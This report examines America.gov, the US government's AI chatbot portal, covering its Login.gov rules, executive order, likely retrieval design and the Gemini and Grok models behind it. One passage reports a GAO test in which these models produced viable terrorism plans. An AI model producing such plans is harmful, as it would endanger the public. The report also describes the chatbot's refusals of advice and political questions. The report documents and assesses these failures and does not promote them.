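| August 31, 2028 | Offer Login.gov on all other covered websites |

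Websites used only by businesses, state governments or other organizations are exempt. So are the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Any other agency that cannot meet a deadline for offering Login.gov must explain why to OMB and Congress, with a personal certification from its head.

Agencies may keep a commercial service such as ID.me or CLEAR alongside Login.gov if it serves people whom Login.gov cannot, or if many users already rely on it. Medicare.gov, for example, offers a choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026). But agencies must present Login.gov as the default for new accounts and phase out alternatives that no longer meet either condition. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Delivering a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, went further, saying that the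 public "should never have to leave the .gov domain" to deal with the government.

Vought also wanted agencies to stop repeating each other's work. If Login.gov has already verified someone to the standard a service requires, the agency should accept that result, adding its own fraud checks if necessary. With the user's consent, agencies should also use details from Login.gov to update accounts and fill in forms, so that a newly married person, for example, might have to type their new name less often.

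Login.gov already had more than 100 million accounts and served more than 700 websites and services, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025). In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that officials had misled agencies by claiming that Login.gov met a federal standard for identity proofing when it did not. Later that year GSA promised to add facial recognition to meet the standard. In July 2026 GAO reported that Login.gov still had fraud threats and technical problems to address. *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov* (Konkel, 2026) reports that GSA brought in the studio that month to help make the service easier to use, but kept the final say over changes.

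America.gov's operators plan to let people complete forms on the site by early 2027, but the memorandum gives agencies until the end of August 2027 to add Login.gov to even their most important services. That deadline falls ten days after the studio's temporary organization has to close.

### What the press reported before the launch

Officials had talked about a portal for months without naming it. By February 2026, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had told reporters that he was working with the studio on a "digital front door" that would spare people from giving several agencies the same information. He also wanted federal websites to look and work more alike, and called the differences between them "jarring", according to Global Government Forum's *US National Design Studio will help create ‘one government approach’ to services*. A November 2025 order on foster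 care had already required the studio to help build a related site, which would assess the needs of people who had been in care and direct them to suitable services.

The Washington Sun reported the name America.gov on September 17 and described the project, citing six current and former officials. Raw Story's *Trump admin risks fresh mess as ex-DOGE staffers roll out new initiative* (2026) summarized the report. The officials expected several agencies to take part in a launch at the end of September, though the date could slip. They described a one-stop website that would use AI and include passport renewals and free tax filing, but the site that opened 12 days after the Sun's report mainly answered questions.

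The tax plan officials were considering would have brought back Direct File in a different form as part of America.gov. The Biden administration had introduced Direct File, a free tool for filing federal tax returns with the IRS, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Liz Pancotti of the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, asked why the administration had changed its mind about a program she called popular and successful. Merici Vinton of the Center for American Progress said that regaining the public's trust would take "careful work". Since taxes account for most of the ten billion hours, free filing could save more time than an easier passport form, although much of the tax paperwork falls on businesses.

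Gebbia led the project, and the Sun reported that Coristine took part. Coristine, a 20-year-old engineer who had also worked for DOGE, joined the studio at its founding. Gebbia asked him to lead its engineers and praised him for caring about both speed and detail. The studio's other engineering work in 2026 included Rampart, an open-source AI model for protecting privacy.

Peter Arnell, 68, joined in May as the country's first Chief Brand Architect, responsible for the presentation of government websites. He had worked for companies including Apple and Prada, and had designed catalogs for the Trump Organization in the 1980s. The Next Web's *The designer whose Tropicana rebrand crashed sales 20 per cent* (2026) described his redesign of Tropicana's orange juice packaging, which shoppers disliked.

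The Sun reported that some officials hoped America.gov would help Republicans in the midterm elections, but an uneven launch could have reinforced doubts about the administration's competence. A launch at the end of September would leave about five weeks before the vote.

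## The launch on 29 September 2026 and how the chatbot answers a question

The National Design Studio launched America.gov at an event it named "Hello, America", in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, a few blocks from the White House. FedScoop reported that Gebbia, Trump's former press secretary Karoline Leavitt and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins gave introductory remarks. Rubio and Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency that runs Medicare, each gave a demonstration. Several Cabinet members attended, and Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to join a panel that afternoon.

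Trump said the project had started "almost on day one" of his administration, though he did not create the studio until seven months in. He named Coristine as the lead engineer and thanked Musk for the original idea of transforming government through technology. He called the site "a reinvention of your government for the 21st century and beyond", according to an Agence France-Presse report in New Vision, *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026). He also said the site was "glamorizing" the federal bureaucracy, according to PBS News' *Trump launches AI-powered government website America.gov* (2026).

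Some of the biggest promises were for features the site did not yet have. *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* (Kniep, 2026), published by an opinionated regional news site, reported Rubio's statement that first-time passport applicants would soon log in, take a photo with a phone and pay online, with "no appointment, no line". A person would still review each application.

Google announced the same day that its Gemini models would help 100 million people reach federal services faster (Kelly, 2026, *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*). Three weeks later, Google's public sector chief, Karen Dahut, gave a similar figure at a company conference (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*). Because Google used the number on launch day, it probably refers to the intended audience rather than a count of visitors.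 At the same conference, GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, called America.gov his "moonshot" and said that "if we get it right, more people will do more with the government". More applications would also mean more work for the agencies that decide them.

### What visitors could do on the first day

The home page opens with a question box and the line "Whatever you need from the government, start here". Sample questions cover booking a campsite, finding care as a veteran, registering a business, replacing a Social Security card and changing a name after marriage. Visitors can type a question or speak it in English, Spanish or French, according to Oberoi. They can rate the reply, copy it or ask a follow-up. The site is free and has no advertising.

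Most federal pages are in English, so an answer to a question in Spanish or French probably depends on translation at some point, which adds another possible source of error.

Visitors can also attach a PDF. Someone who receives a confusing letter from the IRS, for example, can upload it and ask what it means. The site's operators claim to remove personal details from the file first, and Kniep points out that people can also black them out themselves. The answer is then based mainly on the user's document, so the site's assurance that every answer comes from official websites doesn't fully apply. The chatbot can compare the letter with what the IRS publishes, but it cannot check IRS records to see whether the agency sent it, so people who suspect a forgery still need to contact the IRS.

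The chatbot declines some requests. When Scribner tried one of the site's own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the reply began with "I cannot give investment, tax, or legal advice" and then described methods that families typically use, including Trump Accounts. The operators seem to want the chatbot to explain rules and options without recommending one. This is hard in practice, because a person who gets an IRS bill usually wants to know whether to pay or dispute it, as well as what it means.

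The site's FAQ also rules out "campaign or party information". The chatbot became more cautious about politics on the first day, after some of its answers contradicted Trump. It began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking, according to an Associated Press report cited in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

### From a question to a cited answer

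Suppose a visitor clicks on "How do I replace my Social Security card?" According to statements that reporters quoted at the launch, the chatbot draws information from official websites and gives the visitor an answer with links. The steps in between have to be inferred from how retrieval systems usually work and from the chatbot's behavior.

Long before anyone asks a question, a program called a crawler has normally visited websites, followed their links and saved the text it found. According to America.gov, its information comes from about 29,000 websites. Its operators may run their own crawler or use a search company's existing copy of the pages. In either case, the collection should include the Social Security Administration's page on replacement cards and its application form. It may also include an old news release with outdated instructions.

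Next, software makes the collection searchable, usually by cutting long pages into passages of a few paragraphs and building an index. A keyword index records which words appear in which passages. Many systems add a second index based on meaning. To build it, a language model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Passages about similar things get similar lists, so a question about a "lost social" can match a passage headed "replacement card" even though they share no words. Neither Gebbia's disclosures nor the site's quoted statements show which kind of index America.gov uses.

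When the question arrives, the software searches the index. If the index uses embeddings, the software converts the question into numbers the same way it converted the passages, then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest. Often a second program then re-sorts the best few dozen passages and keeps a handful. At America.gov, the search might also be affected by the dates, state and circumstances that the site encourages people to mention, and by their approximate location, which its privacy notice allows it to use. A location could help the system find a nearby Social Security office.

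A vague question can also cause trouble during the search. Someone who has lost a Social Security card and someone who has just married might click on the same suggested question. Both need a card, but only the second needs a new name on it and must prove the change. A well-designed system would find passages on both situations or ask which one applies. If the visitor follows up with "What if I just got married?", the software has to combine this with the first question before it searches again, because the follow-up does not mention a Social Security card.

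The software then sends the question, the chosen passages and the operators' standing instructions to a language model, which Gebbia has said is Google's Gemini or Musk's Grok. America.gov's refusals probably come partly from these instructions. In Scribner's example, the chatbot gave its disclaimer and then answered, which fits an instruction to the model better than a filter that blocks the whole question. The new refusals on politics appeared within hours, too fast for anyone to have retrained the models, but the operators could have edited the instructions or added a filter in that time.

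The answer about the card should be a short walkthrough. Kniep says typical answers give the steps, the documents needed and where to go next. When Oberoi looked at a question about claiming Social Security retirement benefits, the site covered the starting age, how early a person could apply, whether they could apply online and what information they would need to give.

Finally, the system adds the links the site promises. The quoted statements do not explain how it chooses them. In a simple design, the software lists every page it gave to the model. A link then shows only that the model had the page available, and the sentence next to it may still be wrong. In a stricter design, the model marks which passage supports each statement, and a further check can reject unsupported statements. Anyone could test the links by checking each sentence in a sample of answers against the linked page.

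The visitor then follows a link to the Social Security Administration's website and applies there. At launch, America.gov could help people reach the start of the application, but it did not reduce the 87 or more clicks that Gebbia counted in it.

### The 29,000 websites

The agencies' websites all still exist, and America.gov sends people to them, though the slogan "29,000 websites into one" suggests a merger. Scribner and FedScoop report the site's figure as a number of websites, while Oberoi writes of more than 29,000 "official sources", which could also mean individual pages or documents.

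The 29,000 figure probably counts websites, not pages. The White House counted about 26,000 federal websites in 2025, so 29,000 looks like an attempt to include nearly all of them. It would be a tiny number of pages, since FirstGov's search engine already covered 27 million in 2000. A count of websites does not measure how much information the chatbot can use, because a website may have anything from a single page announcing a finished program to hundreds of thousands of pages.

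The figure could mean that the operators have collected and indexed pages from every one of these sites, or that they limit a general search engine to a list of 29,000 approved addresses. The second approach would be much easier to build, and it would count a site even if the search engine had indexed only its home page. The search box on the older portal, USA.gov, also returns results only from government websites, according to the guide *Find What You Need with USA.gov*.

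USA.gov's search includes state and local governments as well as federal agencies. America.gov's sample questions also require state and local information. Businesses mostly register with a state, and a newly married person needs a certificate from a state or local office and often a new driver's license. If the 29,000 websites are all federal, the chatbot would have to answer these parts from federal pages that summarize state rules, or from what the model learned in training.

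GSA could resolve this by publishing the list, with the number of pages it holds from each site and the date it last collected them. Otherwise, outsiders could pick small agencies at random, find a fact that appears only deep in each agency's website, and ask the chatbot about it. A high score would show that the coverage is real, but a low score could mean either that the pages are missing from the collection or that the search failed to find them.

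### Whether the AI is "trained" on government sources

Google and Musk's company trained Gemini and Grok on vast amounts of material besides government text, so Gebbia's remark that the AI was "trained specifically" on one official source cannot mean that the models were trained only on government text. A model trained only on federal websites would also be much worse at understanding ordinary questions, because those sites contain little everyday language.

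Gebbia may have meant fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model a little further on a smaller dataset. The studio could have used federal pages or good sample answers written by staff. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model a tone or format, but poorly for facts that change, such as passport fees.

Gebbia more likely used "trained" loosely to describe retrieval. In that case, anything the models learned elsewhere can still get into an answer. On launch day, the chatbot called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which the administration has rebranded the Department of War. The old name could have come from an outdated official page or from the model's original training.

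At least one reply clearly did not come from agency guidance. When a visitor typed "play Minecraft", the chatbot recited a version of the poem that ends the video game, with the player called a "constituent". Stan, citing TechCrunch, describes this as an Easter egg, a joke that developers hide in software. The joke is harmless, but it shows that the operators can add their own responses and that the site's assurance about "every answer" has exceptions.

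GSA could disclose in a technical description whether anyone gave the models extra training and on what. Testers could also ask the chatbot practical questions whose answers appear in newspapers or on company websites but on no government page. If it often answered correctly, it would have to be using the models' general knowledge or a wider search.

### How soon a change appears

Gebbia's claim that America.gov has agencies' updates immediately would be true if the system opened the relevant pages each time someone asked a question. This would make answers slower, and the system would still need an index to know which pages to open. Agencies' websites could also notify the portal whenever a page changes, but this would need new software on thousands of sites. Most search systems revisit pages on a schedule, checking popular ones perhaps every few minutes or hours and obscure ones much less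 often. If America.gov does the same, "immediately" is an exaggeration, and the delay varies from page to page.

Answers on America.gov can lag behind a change because the site may keep a response for up to two hours, according to its privacy notice. The site may identify the response by a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the question. Identical text always produces the same code, so a second person who asks the same question in the same words can get the stored answer, while different wording normally produces a new code and a new answer. Visitors who click on a suggested question all send the same words, so the most popular questions are the most likely to return an answer from before a change.

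Two hours is no problem for someone replacing a Social Security card, since the rules rarely change. It could matter on the last day to apply for disaster aid, or when a storm closes a local office. In most cases, a bigger risk is that the agency has not updated its own page, which faster collection would not fix.

An agency could easily test the claim by changing a minor detail on a page, noting the time, and asking the portal about it every few minutes in different words until the new detail appeared. Repeating this with a well-known page and an obscure one would show whether the portal reflects changes to both equally quickly.

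### What the site could not do, and what is due in 2027

At launch, nobody could use America.gov to submit a form, pay a fee, see their own records or check on an application. The administration calls this version Phase 1. Phase 2 is due in early 2027, and preview videos on the site show how the portal might then handle Medicare, passports and federal jobs. The table lists the promises made by officials and on the site around the launch.

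| Task | What people are supposed to be able to do | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| First passport | Confirm their details, add a photo, choose a book or card, pay and follow progress | Possibly winter 2026–27; most Americans applying this way by the end of 2027 |
| Medicare | Enroll using records from several agencies, with their permission | Early 2027 |
| Federal jobs | Upload a resume and compare suitable openings by pay, location and remote days | Early 2027 |
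| Name change | Upload one marriage certificate for every agency that needs it | Early 2027, according to Kniep; Gebbia said only 2027 |
| Other forms, applications and renewals | Complete them in one place | Early 2027 |
| Retirement benefits | Get access to them through the site | "Eventually", in New Vision's account of Trump's remarks |

Some of these promises are much harder to keep than others. Matching a resume to job openings may be the easiest, because the government already publishes its vacancies, the user supplies the resume, and a useful version would not need a decision from any agency. A passport application involves one main agency, which was already preparing an online system. The preview video shows a sample fee of $165 and a wait of two to four weeks.

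The name change is harder than either because it involves several agencies. The promise about "forms, applications, renewals" is the broadest and vaguest. The wording Scribner quotes does not specify which ones it covers, so the site's operators could claim to have kept the promise after adding a few popular forms or only after adding hundreds.

TechRadar's hands-on review, *America.gov wants AI to deal with government bureaucracy for you*, called the first version useful but warned that handling passports and Medicare "will require a lot more trust". The chatbot's answer about a form comes with a link, so a careful reader can catch a mistake before acting on it. Once the site fills in and sends the form itself, a mistake can reach the agency's records, and the applicant may not learn of it until the agency rejects the application or sends a card with the wrong name.

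## What the executive order requires of agencies

The features promised for 2027 depend on agencies opening their systems to the portal. Trump's instruction to them is Executive Order 14432, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov". It runs about four pages in the October 2, 2026 issue of the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

According to Bureaucracy Times, the order's purpose section describes America.gov as "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government" and as a point of entry "through which an individual may sign in". This describes the portal the administration wants to build rather than the one it launched that day.

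Under section 2(c), the portal's unified access must not create "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people". The Privacy Act of 1974 defines a system of records as a group of records that an agency searches by name or another identifier, such as a Social Security number. America.gov could let people reach their passport and tax files without violating this requirement, as long as nobody pools the files. A shared sign-in could still create a log of the services each person used, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the order has no rule about such logs.

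Section 2(e) is a commitment that any "super intelligence" used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. In a companion order signed the same day, Trump told the executive branch to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal definition, so section 2(e) applies to the chatbot. No one can check whether the chatbot meets the commitment until someone chooses a measure of accuracy, as the British government did for GOV.UK Chat.

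### Which services the order covers

Agencies only have to connect "covered services", which are federal services with more than 100,000 users a year. The definition excludes tax filing with the IRS, the Department of War (the Defense Department), and the Intelligence Community (a group of 18 federal intelligence organizations), according to Bureaucracy Times and the law firm GT's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*.

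Kniep described the exclusions more broadly, as taxes and "anything tied to national security". That description would exempt programs such as Trusted Traveler, which speeds up border and airport checks for people who pass a background check. The narrower exclusions would not, because the Department of Homeland Security runs the program. The narrower version is probably right, because passports also have a security purpose and the administration has made them a leading example of what the portal will do.

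Because of the military exclusion, some families will have to do part of their paperwork outside America.gov. The Defense Department runs the health plan for people now serving and keeps its own register of their spouses. A sailor who marries would still have to update that register separately, even if America.gov handled the couple's passports and Social Security cards. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a separate department, so its larger services are covered.

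The order excludes tax filing, which is a large part of the work the portal was supposed to reduce, since taxes account for most of the time spent on federal paperwork. The IRS does not have to offer filing through America.gov, but it presumably still could, as officials were considering before the launch.

The threshold of 100,000 also needs a rule for what counts as a user and what counts as a separate service. A program with 80,000 applicants a year and 300,000 website visitors would be covered only if visitors count as users. Social Security could be one service or dozens, depending on whether cards, retirement and disability benefits count separately. Food assistance and Medicaid are far above the threshold, but states take most of the applications, and the order directs only federal agencies.

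### Who has to do what

GSA, OMB and the National Design Studio must jointly establish America.gov as "the single point of entry for Americans to access covered services online", FedScoop reported. Section 4(b) makes GSA responsible for integrating Login.gov as the portal's authentication service. OMB has 90 days to tell agencies how to connect. Its instructions will matter more than the studio's advice, because agencies have to follow them and OMB reviews their budget requests.

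Agencies then have to connect their covered services to the portal. Section 5(b)(iii) also requires every agency to finish adopting Login.gov under Vought's August memorandum, which differs in scope from the order. For example, a small grant program with user accounts has to offer Login.gov but does not have to join the portal. A public weather forecast with millions of readers might have to join the portal, but it would not need Login.gov because it has no accounts.

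The work this requires of an agency depends on what OMB accepts as a connection, because an agency could describe any of three arrangements as integration. Adding a link from America.gov to an agency's page could take an afternoon. Sending a signed-in user to the agency's own form would take longer, because the two sites would need to recognize the same account. Accepting completed applications from the portal and reporting their progress would be hardest, because the agency might have to change decades-old software.

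The phrase "single point of entry" is also open to interpretation. Read strictly, it could mean that agencies must close their own online entrances and send everyone through America.gov, or, more loosely, that people can reach every covered service from America.gov but may still go straight to the agency. The site has worked the second way so far.

### The deadlines

The table combines the deadline in the America.gov order with related dates from other policies.

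| Date | Who must act | What is due | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 28, 2026 | The president's science adviser | Proposed legal wording to define "super intelligence" | Companion order, 60 days |
| December 28, 2026 | OMB | Instructions to agencies on connecting covered services | America.gov order, 90 days |
| Early 2027 | GSA and the studio | First forms and applications on America.gov | Announced plan, with no legal force |
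| August 31, 2027 | Agencies with "high impact" services | Login.gov on those services' websites | August 2026 memorandum |
| August 21, 2028 | The studio | Closure of its temporary organization | August 2025 design order |
| August 31, 2028 | Agencies with other websites that have a sign-in | Login.gov on those websites | August 2026 memorandum |

Neither Bureaucracy Times nor Kniep reports a deadline for agencies to finish connecting, so OMB may have to set one. OMB's instructions are due on the Monday after Christmas. If "early 2027" means by the end of March, agencies that wait for the instructions will have about three months to prepare for the next version of the site. The first services to offer transactions will therefore probably come from agencies that started work before the instructions arrived.

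### A Social Security card and a tax refund

Replacing Social Security cards is clearly a covered service, because the Social Security Administration replaces millions of cards a year and none of the exclusions applies. The agency's online accounts already accept Login.gov, so it has done part of the required work. It would still have to connect the card application to America.gov, however OMB specifies.

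The order does not change who can get a replacement Social Security card. A 2004 law limits most people to three replacements a year and ten in a lifetime, with exceptions for changes such as a new legal name. The Social Security Administration must still check each applicant's identity. America.gov could shorten the form and show applicants how many replacements they have left, but it could not waive the legal limits.

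The IRS's online refund tracker has far more than 100,000 users, but it is unclear whether the exclusion for tax filing covers it. People use the tracker after they have filed, which suggests that the order applies to it. The exclusions also name the whole Department of War but only one function of the IRS, so Trump does not seem to have intended to exempt everything the IRS does. But the IRS could argue that tracking a refund is part of filing, because it pays refunds as part of processing returns.

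The IRS refund tracker asks for a Social Security number, a filing status and the exact refund amount but does not require an account, so the August memorandum on Login.gov does not cover it, even if the America.gov order does. The IRS might meet the order's requirement with a link. If people could see their refund on America.gov itself, the IRS would also have to follow the strict law on disclosing tax information. That law allows the IRS to show taxpayers their own information, but GSA would need legal authority to receive or keep it.

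OMB could settle which services the order covers by listing them. The list would be most useful if it included the doubtful ones, since agencies can easily work out that passports and Social Security cards are covered.

### What an executive order cannot do

An executive order is a formal instruction from the president to the executive branch. GIH's *2025 Executive Order Tracker* (2025), a guide for health funders, explains that an order can set priorities and deadlines and guide how agencies interpret the law, but it cannot change the law, and courts can overturn it. The public gets no chance to comment before the president signs. A later president can revoke an order just as quickly, so the promise in section 2(c) not to create a central system of records is weaker than the same promise in a statute.

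Trump can enforce the order by pressuring agency heads or dismissing those who ignore it, and OMB can raise the matter when it reviews budgets. Members of the public probably cannot sue to have a missing covered service added to America.gov, because executive orders normally end with a clause stating that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. But people can sue an agency that breaks the Privacy Act while connecting a service.

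The order also provides no money, because only Congress can do that. It came two days before the 2027 fiscal year began, long after agencies had prepared their budget requests. They will have to pay for the work from existing technology budgets or ask Congress for more. Login.gov has traditionally charged agencies for its use, an ongoing cost, though they may save money if they stop paying for separate identity checks.

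GT reports that integration must comply with the Privacy Act and with a cybersecurity law that requires most agencies to offer a shared sign-in. The cybersecurity law already exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which may explain two of the order's exclusions. Other laws apply whether or not the order mentions them. The table shows how four of them would affect a plan to let newly married people upload their marriage certificate once for all agencies.

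| Law | What it requires | Effect on a shared name-change service |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | Written consent or another legal ground before an agency discloses a personal record | The person would have to agree to the sharing, or the agencies would need a published ground for it |
| Federal Records Act | Agencies must keep records of their work and may destroy them only under approved schedules | GSA and the agencies would have to decide who keeps the official copy of the certificate |
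| Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act | People with disabilities must have comparable access to federal technology | A blind user must be able to upload the certificate and follow its progress |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | OMB must approve most sets of questions put to ten or more people, usually after public comment periods of 60 and 30 days | A new combined form could need about three months or more for approval |

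The Paperwork Reduction Act may be the easiest law to satisfy, because OMB runs the approval process and wants the portal to succeed. The process still takes time, and GSA had to go through it even for MyUSA's basic profile.

The Privacy Act is more likely to lead to disputes. In most cases, an agency that wants to change how it shares personal records must first publish a notice describing the record system and its uses. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to share more data and to review these notices. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, quoted a critic who suspected that the administration saw privacy rules as an obstacle to "a centralized database of personal information". Section 2(c) rules out such a database for America.gov, but the March order gives people reason to want more detail about who will see their records.

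Programs' differing rules are another obstacle. Food assistance generally treats people who buy and prepare meals together as one household, while Medicaid often starts from who files taxes together. A couple living with a grandparent might therefore have to report a different household size to each program. *Government service delivery needs standard definitions, former government tech leaders say* (Robles, 2026) reports that in July 2026, former government technology leaders urged Congress to align such definitions across federal programs, arguing that the differences burden applicants and complicate services. An executive order can put both programs' questions on one website, but only Congress can merge definitions set by statute.

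### USA.gov, agency websites and people who telephone

America.gov now does much of what Congress created USA.gov to do. USAGov, the GSA program that runs the older site, cites section 204 of the E-Government Act of 2002 as its legal mandate. Trump cannot repeal that section by executive order, so the government must still provide what the section requires.

GSA may not have to keep the USA.gov address, however. The law requires an integrated online system for government information and services. GSA has already renamed the portal once, and it could argue that America.gov now meets the requirement and send visitors there. It would then need to replace USA.gov's human-written guides and benefit finder or move them to the new site. USAGov also runs a Spanish-language website and a contact center where people can talk to a person. A chatbot is a poor substitute for the contact center when someone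 does not know what to ask.

Agency websites will remain necessary even if fewer people visit them. The chatbot writes its answers from their pages, so America.gov would get worse if agencies let those pages go out of date, which a fall in visitors could tempt them to do. The portal also does not remove agencies' legal duties. MeriTalk's *Federal Website Fixes Lined Up by America by Design Order* notes that the 2018 law on federal websites requires them to be accessible, user-friendly and secure.

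According to Kniep, the order does not allow America.gov to become the only way to reach a service, so people who prefer to telephone, write or visit an office should still be able to do so. The 2018 law provides a firmer basis for this promise because it requires agencies to keep a paper, in-person or other alternative for people who cannot use digital services.

Neither rule guarantees good telephone service, because an agency could keep its line open with fewer staff and longer waits. The Social Security Administration set out in 2025 to cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. If America.gov answers enough simple questions, the remaining staff could have more time for callers with complicated problems, but if the agency cuts jobs first, people who cannot use the website will be worse off. Waiting times for calls and office appointments would show which is happening.

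### For and against compulsory integration

Earlier attempts relied heavily on persuasion, and agencies had good reasons to refuse. An agency pays for its own connection and takes the blame if something goes wrong, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to other agencies. USCIS left the first Login.gov pilot for a similar reason. Biden's 2021 order was also cautious. GSA (2021) said its task was to "explore" bringing sites such as Benefits.gov and Grants.gov into a federal front door.

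A portal is also much more useful when it is nearly complete. If a newly married person has to report a name change to five agencies and only four are connected, they still have to discover that the fifth is missing and find its website. People who can't rely on the portal to list everything may go back to a general search engine. A requirement applies to every agency, so each one can plan on the others taking part.

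The White House also argued, in its fact sheet on the 2025 design order, that poor design undermines trust in important public services. The threshold of 100,000 users helps keep the cost of connecting a service in proportion to the number of people who use it. If connecting a service cost $1 million, that would be about $10 per user for a service just above the threshold, but 10 cents per user for one with 10 million users.

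The number of users is a poor measure of how much help people need, though. A program for the families of police officers killed on duty receives few claims, but the claimants are grieving and have probably never used it before. Agencies could connect smaller services voluntarily, but they may finish the required ones first.

Agencies that are forced to connect can also comply only nominally. If OMB sets a short deadline and accepts a link as a connection, agencies will add links, and America.gov will remain mainly a directory. If OMB demands full applications by the same deadline, agencies may put new forms in front of systems that cannot process them, as when the online form for federal retirement still led to paper records in the mine.

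An outage at Login.gov or America.gov might cut people off from a dozen unrelated services at once, including some they need urgently. Estonia's suspension of its cards' certificates in 2017 showed this danger. The risk is a strong reason for the looser reading of "single point of entry", under which agencies keep their own websites open. It also supports letting agencies keep some commercial sign-in services, as the August memorandum does.

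These objections apply mostly to how OMB carries out the order. Requiring every covered service to appear on the portal, with correct instructions and a working link, would cost little and make the directory complete. Moving whole applications onto the portal is more expensive, and the time it takes depends on the age of each agency's systems. OMB could set one early deadline for listing services and separate deadlines for moving applications, starting with services that already have a reliable online application.

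## Gemini and Grok as the models behind the site

Trump's order commits the portal's AI to being transparent, but America.gov does not prominently identify the models that write its answers. According to Scribner, Gebbia told CNBC and The Wall Street Journal that the site uses Grok and Google's Gemini. Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok.

Google confirmed its role in Kelly's launch-day post, which has the page title "Google Gemini powers new America.gov portal". The evidence for Grok is mainly Gebbia's statement. It is credible because Gebbia led the project and had no obvious reason to name a supplier it did not use, but it doesn't establish whether Grok has a large role, such as writing half of the answers, or writes answers only when Gemini fails.

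On launch day, FedScoop asked the White House about its agreements for the technology and did not immediately get an answer. In October, Dahut said that Google was "leveraging Gemini" for the portal but did not, in the remarks Will reported, explain what Gemini does there. As of early December 2026, the administration had not disclosed which versions of the two models the site uses, how it divides work between them, or what the government pays.

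The versions matter because Gemini and Grok are both families of models. AI companies typically sell a large, capable model and a smaller, cheaper one under the same name, and replace both every few months. A public chatbot has to answer quickly, so the operators may well have chosen smaller versions. Asking the chatbot would not settle which versions the site uses, because language models often output the wrong version name.

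This uncertainty limits what tests of the models can show about the portal. For example, FedScoop reported that Gemini, Grok and two rivals produced viable terrorism plans in a GAO test. America.gov may use versions that GAO did not test, and its operators can add instructions and filters that block such requests.

The site also says that "the accuracy of our answers is never influenced by third parties", which presumably refers to advertisers or lobbyists. But Google and xAI are also third parties, and the accuracy of the answers depends heavily on how good their models are.

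### Why a service might use two models

In his reported remarks, Gebbia did not explain why America.gov uses two models. Developers combine models for several reasons, any of which may apply here.

Some services use a small program to send each question to one of several models. A cheap, fast model handles "What does a passport cost?" and a more capable one handles a four-page letter from the IRS. This saves money, but the program can send a question that only looks simple, such as how to put a married name in a passport, to the less capable model. Two people who word the same question differently may also reach different models and get different answers.

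A second model can instead serve as a backup. If each company's service failed 0.5 percent of the time, the chatbot would be down for about 44 hours a year with one supplier, but only about 13 minutes with two whose failures were unrelated. The real gain would be smaller, because a fault in the portal's own search would stop the chatbot whichever model it used. The operators would also have to test the backup as carefully as the main model, since some visitors would get all their answers from it.

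One model can also check the other's draft answers against the official pages and reject statements the pages don't support. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker catches 70 of those but also wrongly rejects 45 good answers. Visitors would then see 885 answers, of which 30, or 3.4 percent, would be wrong, compared with 10 percent without the checker. The other 115 people would have to wait for a new draft or look elsewhere. A checker is little help when the official page is out of date, because both models would be working from the same page.

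Operators sometimes split visitors at random between two models to see which performs better. They may also keep two suppliers to avoid depending on one company's prices and decisions. Fortune (2025) reported a similar reason from GSA about its AI deals in general, which GSA said it kept short to prevent one model from dominating.

### Gemini for 47 cents, Grok for 42

Federal agencies can buy both models through OneGov, GSA's program of government-wide software deals. GSA (2025) announced the Google deal on August 21 that year, offering a package called Gemini for Government for 47 cents per agency. On September 25, GSA (2025) announced the xAI deal, which offered Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months, the longest term of any OneGov AI deal until then. According to The Wall Street Journal, Musk chose the number as a reference to the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

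These prices are close to zero. Agencies previously paid $25.67 per person for xAI access if they bought between 501 and 750 licenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA announces deal with Musk's xAI for heavily discounted access*, so an agency with 501 users would have paid almost $12,900. Under OneGov, a participating department, agency or bureau pays 42 cents in total for all its employees.

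The Google deal was due to end on November 15, 2026, but *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that it will now last until February 28, 2027, its second extension in about two months. The xAI offer expires on March 14, 2027, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*. The table shows the main AI offers on GSA's purchasing page, *Buy SI*, which was updated on November 25. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.

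| Company and product | Price to federal agencies | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |

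AI companies often charge by the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI and Anthropic also started with nominal prices of $1 but have since switched to percentage discounts, so an agency that uses their models more now pays more. Google and xAI could do the same when their offers end. FedScoop reported that a distributor's page for the Gemini offer already states that customers "must renew at a per user price". By then an agency may find it hard to leave. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, wrote that switching involves "unwinding months of institutional dependency".

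GSA claims that OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. If GSA calculated the savings from list prices, the figure is too high, because agencies would not have bought licenses for everyone at full price.

GSA probably does not pay 89 cents for the models behind America.gov. The OneGov offers described here mainly give federal employees a chatbot for their own work. The operator of a public website normally connects to a model through a programming interface and pays for every token. At an illustrative cost of one cent per answer, 100 million answers would cost $1 million. Google's deal also includes its AI platform for developers and 20 percent off its cloud services, so the portal could be using that part of the deal.

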